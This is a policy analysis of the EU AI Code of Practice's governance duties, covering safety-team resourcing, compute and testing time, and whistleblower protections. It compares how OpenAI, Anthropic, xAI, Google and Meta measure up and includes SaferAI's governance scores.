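A board committee can ask for a delay only if staff have had the time and equipment to find a reason for one. Measure 8.2 requires a signatory's management bodies to oversee the allocation of people, money, information and computing power, in amounts appropriate for the risks of its models. Because these amounts depend on the models' risks rather than the company's size, a safety team that was large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's, even if nobody has cut its budget.

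The Measure does not specify whether directors or executives do the overseeing, though the word "oversee" suggests directors. Directors would be a better check, because executives acting alone would decide how many computer chips the safety team gets while needing the same chips for their own launches.

The Code is much more exact about the teams that test models. Appendix 3.4, in the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, calls for testers with relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years' work in the field. It gives them access to the model's internal workings where appropriate, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also get enough computing power for long tests and repeats, and engineers to find software faults that make a model look less capable than it is. The Code gives at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most risks and methods, while the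 testers at Larkfield, the invented company, had four.

The Code has nothing comparable for the executive who monitors risk, the internal auditor or the head of research who owns the risk. It requires only that their resources be "appropriate".

### The few words in the frameworks

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for "overseeing the implementation of this policy, including the allocation of sufficient resources". The phrase does not distinguish between staff, money and computing power. The policy's governance section does not explain what happens if the officer finds the resources insufficient and the chief executive disagrees, and it gives the board no role in the matter.

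Anthropic is more open about why resources fall short. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates, partly to push through work that is otherwise hard to "prioritize and resource". This work needs cooperation, and sometimes sacrifices, from several parts of the company, and can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The Roadmap puts pressure on the company to fund the work, but Anthropic sets the goals and can revise them.

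The section on responsibility in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not mention staff, budgets or computing power. The nearest wording describes the information security programme, which "applies a risk-based approach to allocate resources effectively". Those resources help protect a model's weights but do not fund tests for biological weapons risk. The fuller version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more.

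Staffing at OpenAI is also hard to judge from job titles. Its *Preparedness Framework* describes the members of the Safety Advisory Group as company leaders, who presumably have other jobs, so the number of members is a poor guide to how many hours they spend on a model. In December 2025, nearly five months after the Code's duties took effect, OpenAI was recruiting a head of preparedness to lead the technical work under that framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The advertisement shows that OpenAI was willing to pay for the post, but not who was doing the work in the meantime or how many people would work under the new head.

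Companies disclose more about access to information than about the other three resources. The Future of Life Institute reported in November 2025 that OpenAI's employees can see summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's test results and recommendations, within confidentiality limits. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy promised unredacted Risk Reports to staff with regular clearance, but the company later narrowed that group. Since April 2026 Anthropic has also had to brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly. These promises relate only indirectly to Measure 8.2, which concerns people responsible for risk, not staff in general. But if many employees can read the full report, the people who check it probably can too. OpenAI's summaries are weaker evidence, because someone who sees only a summary cannot tell whether the tests were hard enough.

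Even the November 2025 version of METR's template, which was written to match the Code, contains little on money and computing power. It lists the four resources in the Code's order. For people, it adds that staff should have the skills, training and knowledge for their tasks. For information, it sets out ten groups of questions that the responsible people should be able to answer, such as whether the company's internal models are far more capable than the public knows, and whether a small group of employees could divert a large share of computing power to their own project. The headings "Financial resources" and "Computational resources" have nothing under them. A developer that copied the page would repeat the Code's wording without committing to any amount of money or computing power.

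The Future of Life Institute's comparison quotes Measure 8.2 alongside the measures on decision-making, but describes only who makes decisions. It reports nothing on budgets, staff numbers or computing power in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The Institute may not have looked for such provisions, so this is weak evidence that all five frameworks lack them.

### Counting people

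The same comparison gives a headcount for only one developer, Z.ai, a Chinese company for which the Institute found no published framework. Z.ai has 20 to 30 full-time technical staff on its safety teams. The figure probably comes from the company, because the Institute also reports that the teams prefer not to disclose their mission and scope. For Anthropic, the Institute lists several teams, including alignment science, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and a "frontier red team" that probes for dangerous abilities, but gives no staff numbers.

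The best-known count for OpenAI came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, who told Fortune in August 2024 that departures had reduced the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence from about 30 to about 16. He knew the teams, but he had left the company by then and had resigned over his concerns about safety. He also counted a different group from Z.ai's figure, which covers all technical staff on a safety team, so nobody can rank the two companies from these numbers.

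Applying the Code would require yet another way of counting staff. A researcher who spends a year on long-term alignment theory does safety work in the ordinary sense, but may have no part in assessing the next release. Few lists of safety staff would include the internal auditors who check that assessment, although Measure 8.2 plainly covers them.

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. This is one of the few reallocations with a published number, and it shows how quickly a developer can find people when it decides to. It is less clear how much the move did for Measure 8.2. Security work counts, but reliability mostly means keeping a service running, which customers pay for anyway. Privacy is among the Code's examples of possible risks, but not among the four it requires every signatory to assess. The figure isn't broken down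 by task, so the number who went to work on systemic risk could be anywhere from a handful to most of the 150. It also doesn't show how many people were already doing the work, or how long the engineers will stay.

A company can also match resources to risk by slowing down. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause gives existing staff more time per model, which may help more than hiring people who need months to become useful. The benefit depends on whether the company also slows its training and internal use, because otherwise the same number of safety staff must still deal with more capable models.

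### Counting computing power

Testing a model, studying how it reasons and training another model to monitor it all take computing power. A safety team without enough of it has to rely on other people's results. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped its old 1% rule for testing, which had set a measurable minimum. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was increasing the computing power it devotes to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios gives no figure for the increase or for the earlier amount, so an outsider could not tell how large the change was.

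OpenAI made a much more precise promise in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, over the next four years.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Citing unnamed people familiar with the team, Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

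Those accounts come from people who had lost an argument inside the company, but they agree with each other, and one is from the person who ran the team. It is harder to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then. The 20% could mean a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in July 2023, running for four years. If its total capacity then grew fivefold, the team would end up with 4% of the company's computing power and OpenAI would still have kept its promise. The 20% could also mean a fifth of a fixed quantity of computing, to be used up by July 2027, in which case OpenAI could have given the team very little for three years and a great deal in the fourth. Dissolving the team made the promise almost impossible to keep on either reading, unless OpenAI counted similar work elsewhere in the company.

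The 20% figure was still useful because it let outsiders investigate a complaint about budgets and gave journalists something to ask OpenAI about. But OpenAI made the promise in an announcement two years before the Code, and no auditor or director was publicly assigned to check it. A signatory that made the same promise today would have someone responsible for assurance, who could at least establish what "20%" meant within the first year.

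### Why documents show so little

Readers can check most of Measure 8.1 at least partly from documents, such as a framework that names an executive who monitors risk or a committee's charter. Resources are harder to check this way because they change from week to week as teams compete for the same chips. A framework that a company revises once a year cannot record those changes, and any exact figures in it would soon be wrong. Companies also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since competitors could get a good idea of what they plan to train from their total computing power.

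Even a published figure would be hard to judge, because the Code sets no standard for comparison outside Appendix 3.4. Nobody knows what share of computing power is appropriate for risk management of a model that might help with cyberattacks. The person best placed to notice a shortage is usually someone whose request for resources the company refused, and reports rarely mention refusals.

Percentages also depend heavily on the total they are measured against. Suppose Larkfield uses 100 units of computing power a month: 60 to serve customers, 30 to train its next model and 10 for experiments. Its safety team uses 3 of the 10 units for experiments. Larkfield could truthfully report that safety gets 3% of its computing power, 7.5% of what it uses for research and training, or 30% of what it uses for experiments, and would probably report the 30%.

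Headcounts are also becoming less informative because some safety work is being automated. One of Anthropic's Roadmap goals was to develop an internal method for finding ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with bounties run between April and September. If the comparison is sound, a small team with plenty of computing power did work that had previously taken hundreds of people.

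This also supports judging companies by results instead of resources. A regulator that can find out whether a safeguard holds doesn't need to know how many people worked on it. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the outcome. Results also arrive late. An understaffed team may produce a reassuring report because it lacked the time to find the problem, and the shortage becomes apparent only after the release.

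### A figure the AI Office could ask for

The most useful figure for a particular release is probably the number of business days testers had with a version close to the final model. The Code gives a benchmark of 20 days. Access logs would show when testing started, and the company could not easily raise the number by relabelling other work as safety work. If the number was well below 20, the company would have to explain why less time was enough.

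The AI Office could ask what share of the computing power used for research, training and testing across the whole company went to the people with responsibilities under Measure 8.1 over the past quarter. This leaves out the power used to serve customers, so the share would not fall merely because the product is popular. The share should be counted by person and not by topic. Much research that makes a model safer, such as training it to follow instructions, also makes it a better product, so a company counting by topic could label nearly all of its training as safety work.

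The AI Office should also ask for a record of refused requests for resources. If the safety team requested 5 units of a resource and got 3, the directors and the regulator would learn more from that than from any percentage. The record could mislead, because a manager who expects a refusal may stop asking, and another may ask for twice what she needs. But a company that had to keep it would at least need to decide who can refuse a request, and that person should not be the head of research.

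Developers could probably produce these numbers without much trouble. METR's template suggests that they report similar ones every three months, including the fraction of computing power that goes to internally secret projects and the cost of running AI assistants as a share of researchers' salaries. None of METR's fractions measures spending on safety, but a company that can calculate them can also calculate that.

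The AI Office would do better to specify in advance which figures it wants. If it asked only for records of key decisions, a company might argue that a refused request for chips is an ordinary budget matter. The AI Office would also need staff who can interpret the figures. In July 2025, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of this part of the Code urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and warned that its existing staff constantly faced urgent deadlines.

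## Can staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation?

A safety team that gets too few days for testing can complain to the directors or to the AI Office, but its members will only do so if they expect to keep their jobs. Measure 8.3 of the Code addresses this in its seven examples of a healthy risk culture, none of which is compulsory.

It is much easier to check whether a company has a whistleblower policy that staff can find than whether its leaders set the right tone, which outsiders can hardly judge. Dismissals are also easier to check because they leave records.

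### Leaders, disagreement and incentives

Three of the examples concern how managers run the company: the tone leaders set, staff's ability to challenge decisions, and incentives. Anthropic asks staff for feedback on its Risk Reports and OpenAI provides summaries to employees. Both practices make it easier to challenge a decision, but the public cannot see whether a staff challenge has ever changed one.

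The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, was more concrete about incentives than the final Code published four months later. It suggested rewarding staff for cautious behaviour and for flagging risks internally. The final Code refers instead to sufficient independence for staff who assess risk. Independence probably helps a safety team more, but the change removed the only suggestion that companies should reward staff for reporting risks.

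A small reward for caution might not count for much. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025) points out that most OpenAI staff work "at will", which generally means the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that they could lose lucrative future payouts if it does.

The March draft also called for an approach to risk that was neither inappropriately risk-seeking, nor risk-ignorant, nor risk-averse. The final text calls only for a "reasoned and balanced" one. The change may help cautious staff a little, because a company could have cited the words about risk aversion to sideline a persistent critic. The drafters also dropped a presumption that a company satisfied the Measure if it followed certain international standards or part of a risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. A signatory therefore can't prove that its culture is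 healthy just by showing that it follows them.

### Surveys and reporting channels

A company could put numbers on two of the examples, the anonymous staff surveys and the use of internal reporting channels.

Developers publish very little about whether staff can raise concerns without retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, campaigns for the companies to release their whistleblowing policies and figures on outcomes. In the table of companies on its campaign page, AIWI marked none as publishing outcomes. xAI intends to share information about an employee survey, but as the Future of Life Institute describes it, the survey is about important future developments in AI, not whether staff feel safe to speak up.

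Even published figures would need careful interpretation. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with 1,200 staff, receives two internal reports about AI risk in a year. That is reassuring if a survey shows that nearly everyone knows about the reporting channel and would use it, but worrying if half the staff would be afraid to. Someone also has to judge whether Larkfield handled the reports well, and it should not be the managers criticised in them. The head of internal audit could do this if internal audit covered AI risk.

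### Exactly which disclosures the Code protects

The last of the seven examples is that the company does not retaliate, directly or indirectly. It applies to a person if four things are true:

- the person acquired the information through work for the signatory
- the information is about systemic risks stemming from the signatory's models
- the person has reasonable grounds to believe that it is true
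- the person publishes it or provides it to competent authorities

The Code protects "any person" who meets these conditions, including contractors and people who have left. Someone who turns out to be wrong is still protected if the belief was reasonable, and motives are irrelevant. Legal action counts as retaliation, so a company would be retaliating if it sued a former employee for breaching a confidentiality agreement by giving the AI Office evidence of a systemic risk.

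It is unclear whether the example protects someone who goes public. The Code refers to "publishing or providing information", followed later by "to competent authorities". If that phrase applies to both verbs, the example covers only reports to authorities, not to the press. If it applies only to "providing", the example also covers publication. The second reading is more natural, since people don't publish information to an authority, and the March draft mentioned only "providing". But an employee who gives documents to a journalist has arguably not published anything herself, so she would be unwise to rely on the Code under either reading.

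The Code has a bigger gap in how it treats internal reports. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield learns that the testers had only four days with a model. She tells the head of product, who gives her a poor evaluation and moves her to another team. The non-retaliation example doesn't cover her, because she neither published the information nor took it to an authority. It would have covered her if she had written to the AI Office. Larkfield's treatment of her still looks bad under the examples on challenging decisions and acting on internal reports, but neither mentions retaliation. Most people probably tell a manager first, so the Code's protection is weakest for the reports staff are most likely to make.

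The example is also limited to systemic risk. A report that the company misled its investors or misused its employees' personal data falls outside it, unless the misconduct bears on such a risk. Because the example is part of a promise that companies make to a regulator, an employee fired for raising a concern probably cannot sue under the Code. She would need a law or a contract that gives her that right.

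### From a commitment to an example

The March 2025 draft of the EU Code made non-retaliation a separate commitment and listed five signs of a healthy culture. The July version replaced that commitment with two more signs, one about the whistleblower policy and one about retaliation.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A separate commitment | Examples of a healthy risk culture |
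| Whom it protects | Any worker | Any person with information from work for the company |
| Where the information may go | The AI Office or, as appropriate, national authorities | Competent authorities and, on the wider reading, the public |
| Belief in the information | No condition | Reasonable grounds to believe it |
| Forms of retaliation | Not listed | Listed, including dismissal and legal action |
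| What workers hear every year | That an AI Office mailbox exists, if it does | The company's own whistleblower policy |

The final Code protects more people than the March draft and is clearer about what retaliation means, but it binds companies less. A signatory that punished a whistleblower would have broken the March commitment outright, whereas under the final Code the AI Office would have to argue that the punishment shows an unhealthy culture.

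The Code's second draft restated duties from the EU's Whistleblower Directive. In the third draft, the drafters moved the reference to the Directive to a recital and derived what they called a "modest" non-retaliation requirement from Article 55 of the AI Act. They explained that some stakeholders feared legal ambiguity if the Code's summary differed from the Directive, while several small companies and civil society groups wanted the Code to refer to it. Stakeholders also worried that the Directive did not apply to providers with fewer than 50 employees, although strictly that threshold concerns the duty to set up internal reporting channels.

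In a statement issued with the final text and hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs referred generally to difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints" but did not explain the later change. The most likely reason is that Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks but does not mention whistleblowers, so a separate commitment had a weak legal basis. Pressure to simplify may also have contributed, since the drafters cut the commitments on systemic risk from 16 to 10. In the same statement, the chairs gave whistleblower protection as an example of a gap in EU law and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel.

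### The EU Whistleblower Directive and the AI Office's channel

As the March draft summarised the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, employers must have secure and confidential channels for written and oral reports, and an impartial person or department to handle them. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, give feedback within three months and protect the person who made it from all forms of retaliation. Someone who goes public has protection only in certain circumstances, for example when there is an imminent danger to the public or when nobody acted on an earlier report.

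Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The protection against retaliation takes effect on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Developers' duties began a year earlier. During those twelve months, an employee who reported a breach of the Act could rely on the Directive only if the same conduct also breached another EU law that the Directive covered.

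The Directive protects reports of breaches of the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter, often called "Right to Warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated (quoted in CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*). The AI Act has narrowed this gap in Europe, because a provider that fails to assess or mitigate a systemic risk is now breaking the law. An employee who believes that her company is ignoring such a risk can therefore report a breach, but she has a harder case if the company has properly documented a decision she considers reckless.

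The Directive works through the national laws of the member states, so a researcher in San Francisco cannot be sure it protects her, even if she reports to Brussels. The Code's promise not to retaliate does not depend on where she works.

The Commission opened the AI Office's whistleblower channel at the end of November 2025. Its intended users include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. They can also follow the report's progress and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

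The Commission's whistleblower channel meets much of the chairs' request, which included anonymous communication. The chairs also wanted whistleblowers to have the same rights as those who use national channels, including deadlines for a response, options for going public and clarity about trade secrets. The Commission promises confidentiality on its page but does not mention any of these rights there. It opened the channel eight months before the legal protection began. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported that the Commission acknowledged the gap and stressed the tool's strong encryption.

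Encryption does less to hide who reported a concern when few people had access to the information. If an employer learns that the AI Office has a test result that only six people had seen, the employer can easily narrow down who reported it. Legal protection matters most in these cases, which are also likely to be the most serious.

The final Code does not commit signatories to telling their workers about the AI Office's reporting channel. The March draft would have, if such a channel were created. The Directive requires employers to explain how to report externally, which should fill some of this gap for staff in the EU.

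### American law

Before SB 53, California already protected employees who reported a breach of any law to a government agency or inside the company. The research institute LawAI notes that section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code also bans internal policies that prevent whistleblowing. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, adds protection for some people who disclose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, without requiring them to show that anyone broke a law.

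SB 53 covers fewer companies than the AI Act. Its threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the European one, and it places stricter duties on developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million (METR, 2026). It also covers fewer people, because it protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for addressing critical safety risks. A product engineer who happens to find a problem may not qualify. According to Transformer, SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly and set a lower standard for the information they could disclose.

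SB 53 is more specific than the Code about procedure. Its duties include monthly updates to the person who made a report, quarterly reports to officers and directors, and an annual notice of employees' rights, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The quarterly reports would give a board much of the information it needs to judge whether the reporting channels work.

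US federal law has no whistleblower protection specific to AI. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it was still a bill in July 2026. That month, in a paper also titled *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) judged that the bill already met most of the requirements for strong legislation. They proposed amendments to the subjects and people it covers, and to its penalties, remedies and reporting channels. Without the Act, a researcher outside California who reports a danger that breaks no law may have no protection.

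### OpenAI's policy and the dispute of 2024

OpenAI published its policy after a public row. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, or lose equity they had already earned. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to investigate, and that OpenAI has since dropped the requirement. In July 2024 insiders also complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar such disclosures.

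Under the Code's definition, taking equity from a former employee who had reported a systemic risk to the authorities would be retaliation, because it is a detrimental action against her. A non-disparagement clause that allowed this would not be retaliation by itself, even though it can keep people quiet without being enforced. The Code does not mention non-disparagement terms.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in October 2024, allowed staff to go to a manager, human resources, the legal team or an anonymous "Integrity Line". OpenAI also confirmed that employees may report to government agencies, but continued to distinguish between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. That distinction is reasonable for a leak to a competitor but harder to apply to safety, because the evidence that a model is dangerous will often be confidential test results.

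OpenAI's 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, replaced its previous policy. AI safety concerns are now a separate category, with examples such as breaches of the Preparedness Framework and gaps in adversarial testing. OpenAI acknowledges a report within two business days and gives an update within 30. In cases of alleged retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it checks on the person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case. Two months before the policy's date, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it had no specific timelines.

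AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version and found that the new one fully or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. It considers the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's, but still found gaps:

- OpenAI does not promise the monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or annual notice that SB 53 requires.
- Staff who disagree with an outcome have no stated right to appeal or to go straight to the Safety and Security Committee.
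- There is no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders.
- OpenAI does not clearly make its promise against retaliation legally enforceable.

OpenAI may do some of this in practice, but a researcher who suspects the chief executive of hiding a test result needs to know beforehand who will read her report.

The policy protects people who raise concerns "in good faith", whereas the Code's test is whether they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. An angry former employee with accurate test results would pass the Code's test, but a company could dispute her good faith.

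### Anthropic's channels

Anthropic has three channels for concerns about AI safety: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses, a general forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of frameworks, anonymous reports go to the board as well as the Responsible Scaling Officer, so a complaint about the officer can reach someone else.

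Anthropic dropped non-disparagement clauses from its severance agreements in July 2024, soon after a row over similar clauses at OpenAI. Its Responsible Scaling Policy also bans such clauses where they could discourage people from raising safety concerns. The policy goes further than the Code because it removes this deterrent as well as ruling out retaliation.

Anthropic was slower to publish. In November 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy was not public but that it expected to share more soon. By late January 2026 it had released a policy on reporting non-compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI treats this reporting policy as narrower than OpenAI's.

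Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes the company's anonymous reporting channel as "specifically" for commitments under the Responsible Scaling Policy. This narrow scope matters because Anthropic now uses another document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for regulators. An employee who finds a breach of that framework, for example on cyberattacks, cannot tell from the description whether she can use the channel. Anthropic could fix this by adding the framework's name to the description.

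### xAI, Google and Meta

xAI's framework of August 2025 lets employees raise concerns with government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. The Code's example has no such limit, and many systemic risks are not imminent. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon next year is a systemic risk today.

xAI gave more detail to the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). It has a policy but does not publish it. The policy covers only breaches of laws and regulations, so a concern about a lawful but dangerous release may fall outside it. It allows anonymous reports without specifying any technical protection for the person's identity. When the survey asked which forms of retaliation the policy explicitly prohibits, listing dismissal, demotion and legal action among others, xAI chose "None of the above".

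xAI has signed the Safety and Security chapter, so this is some of the clearest evidence in any of these documents that a signatory falls short of one of the Code's examples. It isn't conclusive, because xAI could prohibit retaliation in general terms without listing its forms. The survey also predates SB 53, which may have led xAI to rewrite the policy. Keeping it off the website is not a failing under the Code if workers can easily find it internally. Former employees usually lose access to internal pages, though, and the Code protects them too.

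In 2025, Google's and Meta's frameworks mentioned neither internal reporting nor protection from retaliation. For Google, at least, this is partly because the rules are in other documents. Google DeepMind pointed the Future of Life Institute to Google's public code of conduct and to several internal policies that cover whistleblowing. It described generous terms, which cover safety concerns even when no rule has been broken and let staff go to regulators if the company misses its deadlines. AIWI still counts Google DeepMind among the companies that have not published a whistleblowing policy. Both descriptions are fair, because the general code of conduct is public but the detailed terms appear to be in documents that outsiders cannot read.

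Meta is not among the five companies whose answers the Institute published. Neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing a policy.

| Developer | Published? | Whom it protects | Non-disparagement terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since October 2024 | Current employees and contractors (2025 survey) | Only in some mutual agreements |
| Anthropic | In part, since the winter of 2025–26 | Also former employees, research partners, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower (2025 survey) | Banned where they could discourage safety concerns |
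| Google | Code of conduct only | The same groups as Anthropic (2025 survey) | Confidentiality or non-disparagement terms may limit public disclosure, but not reports to regulators |
| xAI | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | No | Not stated | Has enforced them against a former director |

The companies' survey answers are self-reported and show little about what happens in practice. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. But AIWI read OpenAI's policy and could not tell how independent the company's report handlers were from its legal team and executives.

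### Cases of alleged retaliation

The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) collected public cases up to November 2025. It found no new reports of retaliation at Anthropic or OpenAI since the previous summer. Most of the newer cases elsewhere were not about systemic risk.

The best-known case at Meta is Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director who wrote a critical book about the company. Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, said Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she breached an order against disparaging Meta. Meta says she signed the non-disparagement agreement voluntarily. Her book is not about dangerous AI models, so the Code's example would not have covered her even if Meta had signed the Code. But a Meta researcher considering going public will probably take note of her case. US labour authorities had earlier ruled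 that some of Meta's non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses were illegally broad.

In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, William Huesman, a former director at Google Cloud, claims that his supervisor blacklisted him after he reported the supervisor's misconduct, including intoxication at work. Google had not responded to a request for comment. The Institute also refers to several earlier dismissals of Google employees who had raised ethical or scientific objections. Google often described these dismissals as security matters or academic disputes. Such cases are hard to judge from outside because a company may give the same explanation whether it is punishing a critic or has a genuine complaint about an employee.

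In July 2025, anonymous insiders at xAI leaked documents about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train the company's Grok models. The concern was privacy, and neither xAI nor Elon Musk had publicly responded by late 2025. The leak is weak evidence about retaliation because nobody reported any, but it suggests that some employees trusted a newspaper more than their managers.

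OpenAI's record looks better after 2024, but a year with few public complaints can mean that staff are content, have left, or are afraid to speak. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo publicly described shortages of computing power and staff for safety work at OpenAI only when they left or afterwards. Several signatories of the Right to Warn letter wrote that they reasonably feared retaliation, given the history of such cases across the industry. These accounts concern the period before OpenAI published its policy, and no public survey from before or after is available for comparison.

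### Is it safer to report internally?

The Code treats active use of internal channels as a sign of health, but some lawyers who represent whistleblowers would advise against using them. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, which tells insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially if the company's lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must act in the company's interest. The US Supreme Court has also held that Dodd-Frank, the main American law on financial whistleblowers, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only inside their company and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

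AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues finding that internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure may reflect how common internal reporting is rather than how risky it is. If nine out of ten whistleblowers report internally first, internal whistleblowers would make up about 90% of the cases even if internal reporting were no riskier than going to a regulator. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes that almost all of them tried an official channel before approaching the media or legislators.

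Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, argues for good internal reporting systems because they detect problems early and reduce misconduct. Speed matters a lot for AI models. A manager who hears on Monday that a test was faulty can delay Thursday's launch, whereas a regulator would probably need weeks to understand the complaint. Companies also legitimately fear that employees will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, and a working internal channel gives staff less reason to do so.

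Internal reporting therefore makes sense for an ordinary technical concern that management would want to know about. The advice to be wary applies much more strongly when the report accuses senior leaders or when acting on it would stop a launch. In those cases an employee should probably take independent legal advice first, as AIWI recommends. A company that wanted to keep such reports internal would need to let employees send them directly to a director or the head of internal audit.

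### The campaign to publish policies

More than 30 organisations and experts supported AIWI's *AI Companies*, the call for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, including the anti-corruption group Transparency International and the Future of Life Institute. Koch wants companies to then publish how many reports they receive and what happened to those reports. AIWI points out that companies in other industries already publish their policies, and sometimes evaluations of how well the policies work. Among technology firms, it names ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment.

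One AI company, which Koch has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. The Code's example would not cover this because the campaigners had not worked for the company, but a signatory that sent such a letter would find it hard to claim that it sets the right tone from the top.

OpenAI, by contrast, discussed AIWI's review of its policy and then issued a better one. It told AIWI that the revision was already under way, so the review may have changed less than the 8 recommendations suggest. AIWI could review OpenAI's policy only because it was able to read it, and it has not been able to review those of xAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

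## Which developers already met the duties, and which had gaps?

Going by public documents, no developer covered all of Commitment 8 when the Code came out in July 2025, and none has done so since. Anthropic and OpenAI came closest. Most developers explain at least roughly how they make release decisions. Far fewer explain who tells the directors whether the system works, and almost none mention staff or budgets.

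SaferAI scored twelve safety frameworks against practices from other industries, and the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' accountability arrangements with the text of Measures 8.1 to 8.3. Neither assessed legal compliance, and they sometimes reach different conclusions about the same company.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

For SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, grouped under four equally weighted headings, one of which is governance. A criterion scores 0% if the framework never mentions it, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for excellent treatment and 100% for exemplary treatment. Saying that the company "may" do something scores lower than saying that it "will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the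 scores for consistency.

The study dates from late 2025, but SaferAI had already published scores on 65 criteria. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI released an earlier report on 17 July 2025, one week after the Code. The later version uses Google's and xAI's rewritten frameworks, but still uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was in force when the Code came out. It now includes notes on version 3.0.

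The overall scores run from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the criteria describe an ideal. A company that copied the best passage on every criterion from its competitors would score 54% overall. On governance, it would score 75%, compared with the developers' median of 20%. The table shows each developer's governance score and its scores on the criteria closest to the Code's four responsibilities, as percentages.

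| Developer | Governance overall | Risk owner | Executive risk officer | Advisory committee | Internal audit | Outside audit | Board committee | Other oversight body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 50 | 75 | 10 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| G42 | 38 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 50 | 90 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
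| NVIDIA | 23 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon | 21 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
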